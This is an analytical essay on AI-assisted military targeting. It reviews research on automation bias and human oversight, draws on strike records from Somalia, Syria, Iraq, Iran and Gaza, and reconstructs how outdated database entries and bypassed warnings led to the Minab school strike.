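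In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people took longer to decide when the stakes were higher, but they also tended to defer more to wrong AI advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that advice made people less willing to withhold judgment, even when the advice was wrong. Paying them for accuracy made them more willing to admit uncertainty but barely changed the effect of the advice. This is worrying for targeting, where "I don't know" is often the right answer and should lead to another image or a call to someone who knows the area.

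Explanations are often proposed as a way to help people catch errors. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model changed how much people relied on its predictions, but they didn't improve accuracy or make people's confidence a better guide to whether they were right. Participants who saw only the prediction were especially good at relying on it more when it was correct. A fluent paragraph about why a building is suspicious could therefore be worse than a plain box drawn around it, unless the paragraph points to evidence the reviewer can check.

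A confidence score can mislead people just as a paragraph of text can, even though it might seem safer. The West Point cadets responded to a description of the adviser that had no bearing on the adviser's accuracy. The pathologists felt more confident with the model's help, and they relied on the model more when they were more confident.

### One permitted action

Software can also influence a decision by limiting the choices. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people watch videos from a simulated delivery drone that ran into ten emergencies. Each time, six possible actions appeared on the screen. Depending on their group, participants could choose from all six, four, two or just one, because an AI had supposedly ruled out the others as unsafe. They had seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all.

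The correct action was available in each of the first nine emergencies. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, and participants then rated how responsible they felt. Those with only one available action felt significantly less responsible than those with two, four or six, whose ratings did not differ significantly from one another. Participants with one action also felt that they had understood less and had less influence on the crash.

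People offered only one action decided faster and more accurately, but the design almost guaranteed this. The simulated adviser was perfect for nine rounds, so anyone who accepted its one action was right every time. Narrowing the choice to four or two actions didn't significantly improve accuracy. Participants rarely rejected every action offered. Even the group with one action did so only 22 times in about 700 decisions, and rejecting it wouldn't have saved the drone.

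Because the adviser was perfect, the experiment didn't test the most important question for targeting, which is whether people would notice if the only action offered were wrong and a better one existed. The tenth emergency doesn't answer this question, because nobody could have prevented the crash. The participants also weren't drone experts, and nobody could get hurt.

Still, the result about responsibility is relevant to screens that offer one proposed target and ask for approval. If reviewers feel that the decision isn't really theirs, they may put less effort into checking it, though Faas and colleagues didn't test that. Offering two choices might restore the feeling of responsibility without restoring control. Faas and colleagues warn about such "pseudo-choices". A button labeled "reject" would be one if rejecting a target only sent it back to the same reviewer an hour later. (Feeling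 responsible is also a separate matter from being responsible in law.)

### Can human review be more than a formality?

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that "human in the loop" is often a reassuring label for systems in which the person has no evident effect. They cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, which found that people and AI together made worse decisions, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them improved decisions when people alone had outperformed the AI, but worsened decisions when the AI alone had outperformed people.

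The Army's 2021 test fits that pattern, since people were much more precise than the AI and the two together did better than either alone. If a newer model were right 97 percent of the time, a tired reviewer who overruled it might be wrong more often than right. Considered alone, that would be a reason to remove the reviewer.

Targeting requires more than identifying objects accurately. A reviewer who knows that a barracks has become a school can provide a valuable check even if they are worse than the model at recognizing trucks. The review becomes a formality when the reviewer has only the same image the model was given, a few seconds to decide, and no practical way to stop the process.

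The case for keeping people involved therefore depends on how their job is designed. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, say that effective oversight needs suitable people, enough time, a good interface and clear responsibilities. They also propose several layers of oversight, in which one person checks individual outputs as they arrive, others watch for a gradual decline in the model's performance, and compliance staff enforce the rules. In a targeting cell, someone other than the busy reviewer would track how often the model is wrong and be able to switch it off. Gaube and colleagues agree with the critics that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control.

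Checking everything equally may be a poor use of limited time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak and concentrate on borderline cases. Analysts could similarly spend a few seconds on a tank in open desert and half an hour on a warehouse in a town. This works only if mistakes are concentrated in cases that look doubtful, because a school that the software marks as a barracks with high confidence would get only the quick check.

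The West Point results and *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) make training look worthwhile. In the 2026 study, training made 32 intelligence analysts better at telling real images from AI-generated ones. This shows that professionals can improve at a difficult visual judgment, although these analysts weren't choosing targets or reviewing a machine's advice. But training doesn't give a reviewer time to open a target folder when the cell has to make 1,000 decisions an hour.

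### When several people check

Several people usually review a real target, but experiments rarely test that arrangement. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026), a review of the research, found 34 papers that paired one person with one AI, but only seven in which two people worked with an AI and six with larger groups of people. Games were the most common setting.

Several reviewers could be much better than one if their mistakes are independent. The table is based on the sonar searchers' rates, rounded, and on the assumption that a mark goes forward only if every reviewer accepts it.

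| Reviewers | Wrong marks accepted | Right marks kept |
|---|---|---|
| One | 27% | 78% |
| Two | 7% | 61% |
| Three | 2% | 47% |

Three independent reviewers would stop nearly all of the wrong marks but also lose more than half of the real targets. A commander under attack might not accept that loss. In practice, both effects would probably be weaker, because reviewers who see the same box on the same image tend to make the same mistakes. The second reviewer may also relax because the first has already approved the target. A lawyer who receives a target labeled "confirmed launcher" is usually checking whether the strike would be lawful, and may reasonably assume that someone else has checked that the target is a launcher.

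Whether analysts work independently probably matters more than how many there are. Having two people search together was one of the remedies that failed to fix the rare-target problem. Breast screening can instead use double screening, in which two people read each case. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding catch trials, cases with a known answer, did not improve sensitivity over double screening. A targeting cell could copy double screening by giving the second analyst the image without the machine's box or the first analyst's verdict, at least for buildings and crowded areas.

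Supervisors could still use planted cases to measure their reviewers' performance. If they slipped 100 wrong detections into the queue each month, they would learn how many the reviewers catch and whether that number falls on busy days. They would have to remove every planted target before anyone could strike it.

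## What strike records from recent wars show

Outsiders can compare the number of strikes and reported civilian deaths before and after a military adopts new software, although they can't insert test cases into a targeting cell's queue. Airwars has the records needed for this comparison in Somalia, where US forces have carried out air strikes since 2007, mainly against the Islamist armed group al-Shabaab. The evidence from Syria, Iraq and Iran consists of individual cases and official totals.

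### Somalia before and after Maven

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), which The Intercept published with Airwars, compares the two years before the Maven detection models reached Somalia with the two years after. Manson's book dates their arrival to December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the version on Airwars' site, places the models at Baledogle, an airbase that US special forces used. The counts below come from Bot Mutiny's summary of the article, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the deaths per strike are calculated from those counts.

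| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than before. The higher rate accounts for the other 19 additional deaths.

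That higher rate might be evidence about accuracy, but it is based on few cases. About 9 of the earlier strikes and at least 31 of the later ones reportedly harmed civilians. If the risk had been the same in both periods, chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in four. Deaths per strike are even less stable. If one of the earlier strikes had killed ten more people, the earlier rate would have been 0.55 deaths per strike, higher than the later one.

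The death counts are minimums, and some of the reports behind them may be weak. An older Airwars page, *US Forces in Somalia*, listed 91 to 167 likely civilian deaths since 2007 and 244 to 407 alleged deaths. The two new minimums total 104 for only four years, which is more than the older page's low estimate of 91 likely deaths, so they probably include reports that Airwars once graded as less certain. The records also cover strikes that people attribute to the United States but that it has not confirmed.

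The military's own casualty counts can be unreliable. After a strike near the town of El Buur, Somalia, on April 1, 2018, US Africa Command announced that it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. A year later, it acknowledged that a woman and a child were among the dead, according to The Intercept (2019). They were the first civilian casualties it had confirmed in the country.

### The rules changed first

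Maven's arrival was one of several changes to US operations in Somalia in 2017. In March, about nine months before Maven's models arrived, President Trump designated part of the country an "area of active hostilities". Until then, US forces needed near certainty that the target was present and that they would not harm civilians. The new rules dropped that standard and, as The Intercept (2019) reported, required less vetting by other agencies. Donald Bolduc, who commanded US special operations forces in Africa until June 2017, told Amnesty International that the burden of proof for choosing whom to target had changed. Officers lower in the chain of command could now approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors.

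A drone pilot quoted in The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter* said there was "almost no quality control on the vetting" of strikes in Somalia. He said a strike in Afghanistan normally had to pass five checks, such as the absence of civilians, but the requirements were looser in Africa. Gen. Thomas Waldhauser, then head of US Africa Command, said the relaxed rules let the military go after targets faster, which is a reason for the faster pace unrelated to software.

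The timing supports him. Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) counted 34 US strikes between the new designation and the end of 2017, more than in the previous five years combined. That was almost four a month, and most of those months came before Maven. In 2018, Maven's first full year in Somalia, Amnesty counted 47 strikes, still about four a month. The pace then tripled to 12 a month in January and February 2019. Amnesty's totals differ from Airwars', but they suggest that the first surge resulted from the new rules rather than Maven's models. The 2019 jump came too late to be an immediate effect of Maven's arrival, though better models or wider use could have contributed to it.

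Shabibi's "before" period therefore mixes two sets of rules, with roughly the first two-thirds under the strict rules and the last third under the loose ones. A fairer test would compare April to November 2017 with the same months of 2018, when the loose rules applied throughout and the models were new. But at four strikes a month, each side of the comparison would have only about 32 strikes.

It is also unclear how much the troops used the software, which special operators there disconnected for a time. The Pentagon keeps the number of AI-aided strikes secret, so anywhere from very few to nearly all of the 153 strikes may have involved a Maven detection.

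The models analyzed drone video, and their developers had first trained them on thousands of hours of footage from Somalia, so Somalia was probably one of the easier places for them. Manson's book says the first models' accuracy sometimes fell below 10 percent, but that figure may not apply to Somalia. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told her that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars, and she writes that mistakes there carried less operational risk. If so, the military may have tried out its weakest models where it expected the least scrutiny.

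The strike records still don't support the claim that Maven made strikes visibly safer for civilians in Somalia. If deaths per strike had halved after December 2017, 153 strikes would have killed about 30 people, but Airwars recorded at least 79 deaths. Shabibi writes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, and the counts support that conclusion for Somalia. Palantir told The Intercept and Airwars that its technology was critical to protecting civilians in war, but the published reply gives no figures.

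The counts can't show that Maven caused the extra deaths either. If the looser rules alone had doubled deaths per strike to 0.78, the actual rate of 0.52 would mean that something else, perhaps Maven, had cut it by a third. If the rules had not affected the rate, something else must have made strikes deadlier. Separating the software's effect from that of the rules would require a list of which strikes used Maven. Shabibi acknowledges that firm conclusions about AI's role are nearly impossible without one.

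Repeating the comparison with today's better models would be harder because US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, as DeCamp (2026) reports in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*. The 104 strikes are the command's own count, and the rate of harm cannot be calculated from that number alone.

### A correct detection in Barisha

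In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha in northwestern Syria. A laborer named Barakat was riding home through the village with two friends after a day's work at an olive press. They were about 300 meters from the compound.

Most US surveillance was pointed at the compound, and the people watching missed the vehicle. According to Shabibi, who draws on Manson's book, Maven's software marked the vehicle, and the ground commander then called in an attack. The attack killed Barakat's two friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat told the US broadcaster NPR that he lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

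The US military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians. The Pentagon opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, when Manson's book came out.

On this account, the software found a vehicle that people had missed. A test would score that as a correct detection, and it could fairly be used as an example of what computer vision adds. But marking a vehicle does not show who is inside. A commander with troops on the ground at night had to decide whether a vehicle close to the raid was a threat, and it is not public what else the commander saw or how much time there was.

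Without the detection, the three men might have driven home. Better recall can add to civilian harm if the checks that follow are no better than before, because armed forces then consider more vehicles as possible targets. The same ability has presumably also helped troops detect armed men in other cases, so Barisha doesn't show which effect is larger. The Barisha case also almost certainly involved live aerial video, since a satellite that passes overhead for a few minutes is poorly suited to following a car through a village.

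### Eighty-five targets and one student

The US strikes in Iraq and Syria on the night of February 2, 2024, probably relied more on satellite images. They hit more than 85 targets after a drone attack on a US base in Jordan. US Central Command listed command centers, rocket launchers and supply facilities among the targets, and satellites can photograph such sites days before a strike.

Schuyler Moore, then the command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that month that machine learning had helped identify the targets. "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats," she said, as quoted in *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, an Independent article reposted by Newswav. In her published remarks, she didn't say whether the models had searched satellite images or drone video for these strikes.

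One of the strikes killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student in Iraq. His brother Anmar said it hit a parked car a few meters from him. In a late 2024 report, the Pentagon found it "more likely than not" that two civilians had died that night, but in a review released in the summer of 2025 it acknowledged one death. The family received a condolence letter dated January 2025 that gave no details of the strike.

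According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), when reporters asked whether AI had contributed, a spokesperson first replied that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process." The spokesperson then said that the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among the 85 that Moore had described.

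These answers are hard to reconcile. If the command can't tell whether the strike belonged to a group that its own technology chief linked to AI, the lack of any indication means little. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments and says they have not examined the technology behind the choice of target, so they would not show whether software was involved.

A full record might still show that AI had little to do with this death. On the brother's account, al-Rawi died because he was near the car, so software need not have mistaken him for a fighter. A satellite image might have helped somebody choose the car or the site around it, but it couldn't show who would be standing there when the weapon arrived. That would have required a final check, probably by drone, and someone willing to delay the strike. But if a model had wrongly marked the car or the site, the mistake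 that killed him would have begun with the software. A log of the detection, the image behind it and the people who approved it could show which of these happened, and keeping one would cost little compared with the strike.

### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel began their war on Iran on February 28, 2026. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the Washington Post attributed the pace partly to AI, according to Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026). The total later reached about 13,000. O'Connor's Newsweek analysis, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), gives that figure for the first month, whereas The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* gives it for 38 days, citing a Central Command fact sheet.

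Striking a thousand targets in a day means striking one every 86 seconds on average, but staff may have spent much longer than that on each. If 100 teams had shared the first day's work evenly, each would have had ten targets and up to 2.4 hours for each one. If staff had developed the targets over the previous 100 days, they would have needed to finish only ten a day.

The strike rate therefore doesn't show whether the review was hasty or careful. The time available for each target depends on how many people worked on the targets and when they started, and the Pentagon has published neither. Even long preparation doesn't guarantee a careful review. The first day's targets included the school in Minab, and the inquiries into that strike have to consider information that had been on file for years.

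The pace also dropped quickly. Excluding the first 1,000 targets leaves about 12,000 for the other 37 days, or about 324 a day. Iran's UN ambassador has alleged that the US military used AI to select about 2,000 targets in four days, according to NewsAgo's *Iran denounces U.S. use of AI in war* (2026), a digest of news reports. Iran has an interest in blaming the technology, but the number is at least compatible with the US totals, since it would mean about 330 targets a day after the first day. One would expect such a drop if commanders had saved up a long list of targets for the opening and then had to find or confirm new ones as they went.

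The later targets may well deserve more concern than the first thousand. Staff could have worked on the opening list for months, but a launcher that appeared in the third week had to go through the shorter process for dynamic targets. O'Connor quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, who thinks the time for review was "exceedingly small". Feldstein doesn't say how long it was, and his warning is more plausible for the later targets.

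It is also hard to say how much of this Maven did. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, says the platform supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran. "Supported" could mean that a model found the target in a satellite image, or that an officer used Maven's map to view a target analysts had found years earlier by other means. No public breakdown separates the role of satellite images from that of drone video, intercepted messages and old files.

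### When the list runs out

By July, Adm. Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had told the Pentagon and the White House that the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted", according to Axios sources cited by O'Connor. This could mean that little of military value was left, which would be good news for the US, or that the military had run out of targets it knew how to find while Iran kept others hidden. O'Connor points out that US leaders made similar remarks during the wars in Korea and Afghanistan, so the problem is much older than AI, although software that speeds up targeting brings a force to the end of its list sooner.

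When few real targets are left, commanders can slow down or keep up the pace by accepting targets that are less valuable or less certain. If they keep up the pace, people need the detection models more, but the models become less reliable because a larger share of their marks are false. A reviewer who got used to the model's marks in the first week of a war should trust them less in the tenth, even if the software hasn't changed.

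Whether all these strikes brought the United States closer to its aims is disputed. Cooper says they did, and that the military met its objectives in less than 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to project power beyond its borders. He also credits AI with shortening some processes from hours or days to seconds. Patricia Brennan, an Air Force officer writing for the Washington Institute, adds a benefit that strike totals don't measure. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command said AI had cut the time to get threat intelligence to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, which could save a crew's life whether or not the war was going well.

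Feldstein answers that "leaders have conflated speed/scale with military victory." O'Connor reports that in late November, almost nine months into the war, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and the few oil tankers that ventured into the Strait of Hormuz, which was effectively under blockade. This suggests that Iran had not suffered a lasting loss of its ability to act outside its borders.

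The critics have the stronger argument about the war's outcome, though less clearly about its cause. "Degrading" an enemy's power is a lenient test, because almost any successful strike will do it, and here the commander was judging his own campaign. But the war's failure to end doesn't show that fewer or slower strikes would have worked better. A government can survive the loss of 13,000 targets because the strikes hit the wrong things, because it repaired the damage, or because no amount of bombing would have made it give in. Only the first could be a failure of targeting software, and even then people chose the aims. O'Connor writes that former officials think the systems mostly worked as designed.

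Better evidence would come from checking results after each strike. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the greatest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", more than in whether a person or a machine decides. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing procedures can repeat such errors faster. He also says militaries don't get tools that would help prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them. For instance, the same detection models could search recent images for signs of civilian use at sites already on the target list. This use may attract less interest because it wouldn't increase the number of targets struck.

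### Twenty seconds in Gaza

Unlike the 86 seconds in Iran, the best-known figure from Gaza is the time spent on each target. An Israeli intelligence source said he would "invest 20 seconds for each target" when reviewing the output of a system called Lavender, and do dozens a day. He saw his role as only "a stamp of approval". Airwars reports that Lavender at one stage identified 37,000 people as potential targets because of their apparent links to Hamas. At 20 seconds each, one person could approve the entire list in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days.

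The figure comes from one anonymous source and may not be typical. Lavender scored people rather than marking objects in satellite images, so its errors don't show how often a model mistakes a truck for a launcher. The reviewer's position is more comparable between the two kinds of system. Twenty seconds may be enough to notice that a box on an image surrounds a haystack, but not to find out whether a man belongs to an armed group.

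### Satellite images of US bases

MizarVision, a company founded in Hangzhou, China, in 2021, uses AI to filter and label satellite images from Chinese and Western sources. Just before the war it published pictures of US F-22 fighters at Ovda, an Israeli airbase. During the war its pictures showed tanker aircraft, two US aircraft carriers, and planes gathered at bases in Saudi Arabia and Qatar. In May 2026 the State Department sanctioned the company, citing arms-related help to Iran.

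This is almost purely imagery triage, and an easy case of it. Aircraft parked on an airbase are large, have distinctive shapes and stand on plain concrete at known locations. Good results there wouldn't show that the company's software could find a launcher under trees.

Anyone who knows what an F-22 looks like from above can check whether MizarVision's software labeled one correctly in its published images. Almost nothing known about Maven can be checked this way.

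## The Minab school strike: what the inquiries and reporting found

On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, US cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran, killing at least 157 people, 123 of them children. The building had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and US target records still listed it as a military site. The New York Times (2026) reported this explanation on March 11 as the preliminary finding of the military's own inquiry. The Pentagon has not published the full inquiry, so most public information about the causes comes from anonymous officials, who disagree about how much the software contributed.

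### A decade of visible changes

Commercial satellite images show how the school became separate from the base. The dates below come mainly from CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* and The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*. The 2019 entry comes from The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times report.

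| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2013 | The building and the base share one compound |
| 2015 to 2016 | A wall goes up between them, and the school gets its own entrances |
| 2017 | Images show an outdoor play area |
| 2019 | A US analyst records the changes |
| 2022 | More walls separate a medical clinic from the buildings around it |
| December 2025 | An image shows dozens of people in the courtyard, apparently playing |
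| February 28, 2026 | Missiles hit the school |

The Associated Press's *Outdated intel likely led U.S. to carry out deadly strike* (2026) dates the wall to about 2017, perhaps because its reporters had different images. Even if the wall was built that late, the school had been separate for about nine years when the missiles hit it.

The watchtowers near the building disappeared, three public entrances opened, a sports field appeared on the asphalt, and the walls turned blue and pink, with murals bright enough to see from space. These changes were stronger evidence of a school than the new wall, since military bases build walls too. Online maps labeled the building as a school, and The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* shows that nobody was hiding it.

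The analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 recorded them in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database. The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* reports a similar account from a US official, who said one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years ago, but the discovery did not spread far enough among agencies and military staffs. According to The Decoder, analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the database.

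The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old. If so, a newer photograph would have helped, but even the old imagery should have shown the wall and the play area, which were enough to raise doubts.

The reports about the 2019 note may all come from one investigation. The Decoder credits the Los Angeles Times but mentions a Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) reply to Bloomberg. *Bloomberg узнало об ошибках США перед ударом по школе в Иране* (Шафирко, 2026), a Russian state media item of June 27, attributes the same story to Bloomberg. The Los Angeles Times probably reprinted Bloomberg's article. The official who spoke to the Associated Press may be a second source or the same person talking to two news organizations.

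### MIDB and MARS

The official target database is the Modernized Integrated Database, or MIDB, which the DIA oversees. It dates from the 1980s, and people still enter much of its information by hand. Each site has a "basic encyclopedia" number, and one agency is responsible for keeping its entry up to date.

An analyst who spots a school where the database lists a naval building has to tell whoever is responsible for the entry, and somebody has to type in the correction. If the analyst writes a note in a separate tool instead, that person may never see it. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one, according to The Decoder.

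It isn't clear who was responsible for the Minab entry. A person familiar with the process told the Washington Post that it was probably either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff. Investigators also examined the NGA's work. Intelligence officers are supposed to check old DIA records against the NGA's images or data.

MIDB's replacement, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), is meant to automate much of the work but is years behind schedule. In 2020, the GAO pointed out long-standing deficiencies. Targeting staff already knew about the problem of old data by then. In the mid-2010s, some US target data on Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

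Staffing and priorities made the problem worse. The DIA had focused more on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea than on Iran's navy. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. He still saw no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

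MARS might have helped by connecting more sources, but a new database doesn't correct old entries by itself. If engineers had copied the Minab entry into MARS without the analyst's note, MARS would still have listed the school as a naval building.

### The warnings that commanders bypassed

CNN reported on July 7 that MIDB and MARS both contained warnings that users had to update the information on Iranian targets before relying on it. Common Dreams quotes CNN as saying the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were part of the platform on which staff develop targets. Senior commanders approved the targets anyway, and two of CNN's three sources said they did so for "expediency".

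The fullest summary of that report, 袁's (2026) *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* for China's Xinhua news agency, describes the pressure behind the decision. Just before the war and for weeks after it began, Pentagon leaders pushed lower-ranking officers to supply targets quickly. Analysts could not update everything, so they started with missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets that most directly threatened US forces. Many lower-priority entries went unchanged, some with information ten years old.

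Updating the mobile targets first was sensible, because a launcher can kill people the same day and its last known position may be useless within an hour. The argument for hurrying is much weaker for a fixed building. If analysts had needed another three days to check the compound in Minab, its buildings would still have been there. Commanders might have lost some surprise, and the people and equipment inside could have left, but commanders could have postponed striking the doubtful buildings without giving up the whole opening attack.

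Analysts may also have been able to check every target that had a warning. Suppose 600 of the first day's 1,000 targets had warnings, and each took an analyst 30 minutes to check. That would be 300 hours of work, or one eight-hour day for 38 people. The real numbers are not public, and difficult sites would take much longer. But the DIA and the NGA have dozens and perhaps hundreds of analysts at the military commands, and the United States chose when the war would start.

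If the databases attached these warnings to most Iranian entries, the warnings would not have helped anyone tell the school from a real depot, and people tend to click past a warning that appears on nearly everything. An alert that an analyst had reported a possible school would have been much harder to ignore, but that information was in the other tool.

### The morning of February 28

It was a Saturday, the start of the Iranian school week, and hundreds of children are believed to have been in the building. Some were children of Guard officers at the base, and others came from local families. When staff heard that bombs had started falling on Tehran at around 9:40, they began calling parents to collect their children. State media announced at 10:15 that schools across the country were closing.

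The provincial governor put the strike at about 10:45. A satellite image taken around 15 minutes earlier shows no damage. A father who lost two sons told the Washington Post that he reached the school at about 11:20, before the first explosion. It is unclear which account is right.

The number of missiles is also uncertain. A UN fact-finding mission counted two, while Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, reports three. The Associated Press could not establish how many hit the school itself.

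Just Security writes that after the first impact the principal moved pupils into a prayer room and called parents, and that the second missile hit that room. The father, however, remembered two more blasts five or ten seconds after the first. The timing matters because a gap of several minutes, unlike one of five seconds, might have been enough for someone to notice the mistake and stop a later missile, if the military was watching the site and had a way to redirect or abort the missile.

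The missiles almost certainly hit the points they were aimed at. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that the attack used accurate guided weapons that had not gone astray. Satellite images show at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 meters, so the school was one of several places hit in the compound.

The planners' intended target is less certain. One of the Washington Post's sources said the school building was an approved target, listed as a factory. Another knew of an arms depot target in the area and could not say whether the military had hit the school by mistake or taken it for the depot. A more accurate missile would not have saved the school under either source's account. The New York Times reported that the DIA's coding labeled the school building as a military target, which supports the first source's account.

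Iranian state media gave the death toll as 168 children and 14 adults. Airwars later identified 157 of the dead by name, including 26 school staff and five parents, and estimated the total at 157 to 168.

### How later steps carried the error forward

Once the wrong label was in the database, staff could carry out the later steps correctly and still attack the school. A planner looking for Guard naval sites would find the entry, and an analyst could measure the building's position exactly. Staff would underestimate civilian harm because they thought the building was military. Checking the no-strike list would not reveal the error if nobody had registered the school on it. Just Security argues that legal review would also have missed the error if the lawyers relied on the DIA's label.

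The target would have passed several checks by the end. If each relied on the same label, together they provided little more support than a single check, though a commander could reasonably take them as strong support.

Faster software makes this worse by giving people less chance to learn from the first mistake. Suppose one target entry in 200 wrongly lists a civilian building as military. A staff that prepares 20 targets a day will include such an entry about once every ten days, and can stop and recheck the rest after the first bad strike. A staff that prepares 1,000 targets for the opening day will include about five, and all five may be struck before anyone understands what went wrong with the first.

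Speed could also have given staff more time to check old entries. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), which summarizes Bloomberg's reporting, Maven cut some work on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. But the pressure that CNN's sources described suggests that much of the time saved went into producing more targets.

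### The dispute over Maven's part

In March, officials told the New York Times that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame, but that the error was more likely a common human one. Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, also described a military "targeting error". On the same day, however, the Washington Post reported that Maven had suggested targets for the Iran campaign, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. A former senior defense official cautioned the Post against assuming that Maven was at fault, because the United States had kept target lists for Iran for decades and this site was probably already on one.

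A week later, Albergotti (2026) reported in the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that his sources blamed the people who gather intelligence and study satellite photos. He added that AI would probably not have made the same mistake, because it can take in far more information, and that a simple internet search could have prevented the strike.

The reports of June and July shifted attention to the missed note and the bypassed warnings. In September, Bloomberg's sources in the internal review described a larger role for Maven. They said military records still listed the school as a Guard facility, and that Maven then included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. *Удар США по школе в Иране* (Калинин, 2026), a summary in the Ukrainian magazine Focus, adds that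 some staff had expected Maven to expose outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself. Palantir denies that this was Maven's job.

Most of these findings are compatible. The mistake began when people failed to correct a record, which Maven then passed on as a recommendation. Some of the people who should have checked it seem to have thought that the software already had. This automation bias is easy to understand, because Maven combines so many data sources that a user could easily assume it also compares them. Albergotti may be right that AI could have caught the error, but a system that can identify a school will not necessarily do so unless someone has configured it to.

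The accounts still conflict over AI's role. Albergotti wrote that the early speculation about AI had "turned out to be wrong". If Bloomberg's sources are right, the speculation was only partly wrong, since Maven gave people a reason not to check. Their account deserves more weight on this point because they were involved in the internal review, whereas much of Albergotti's article describes what reviewers would normally have done. But all these sources are anonymous, and the DIA, Central Command and Palantir each have an interest in blaming others.

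The July and September reports are also in some tension. CNN reported that commanders were told the intelligence was old and went ahead, while Bloomberg reported that staff relied on Maven to reveal old intelligence. These may have been different people, or some commanders may have felt able to bypass the warnings because they expected Maven to catch anything serious. The investigators' interviews might settle this.

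"Recommended" could also mean several things. Maven may simply have filtered an existing list for naval sites and sorted the results, which older software could do. Staff would then probably have found the same target without AI, though perhaps not on the first day. Or Maven may have combined evidence from several sources into a new assessment that the building was worth attacking, which would have added unjustified confidence to a bad record. Summaries of Bloomberg's published findings do not show which it was.

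The role of Anthropic's Claude is even less clear. The Decoder writes that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times says that Claude helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. Neither connects Claude to the school.

David Petraeus, a retired Army general, said on October 23 that he believed a human had made the final decision. Bloomberg reported nothing that contradicted this. It remains unclear what that person knew and had time to examine.

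None of these accounts mentions a Maven detection model marking the school in a satellite image. The strike is therefore evidence about databases and the Maven Smart System, but provides almost none about the detection models' recall or precision. Satellite images matter to the case mainly because they had shown for years that the building was a school, but that information never reached the target record.

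### One person where there had been ten

Bloomberg's sources said Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, as part of cuts of about 90 percent to such teams across the Pentagon. They also said nobody from the team checked the Minab site before the strike. Central Command's spokesman, Capt. Tim Hawkins, had denied in March that only one person was assigned to this work, but he gave no other number. Both statements could be true if one person remained on the original team and others had related duties elsewhere.

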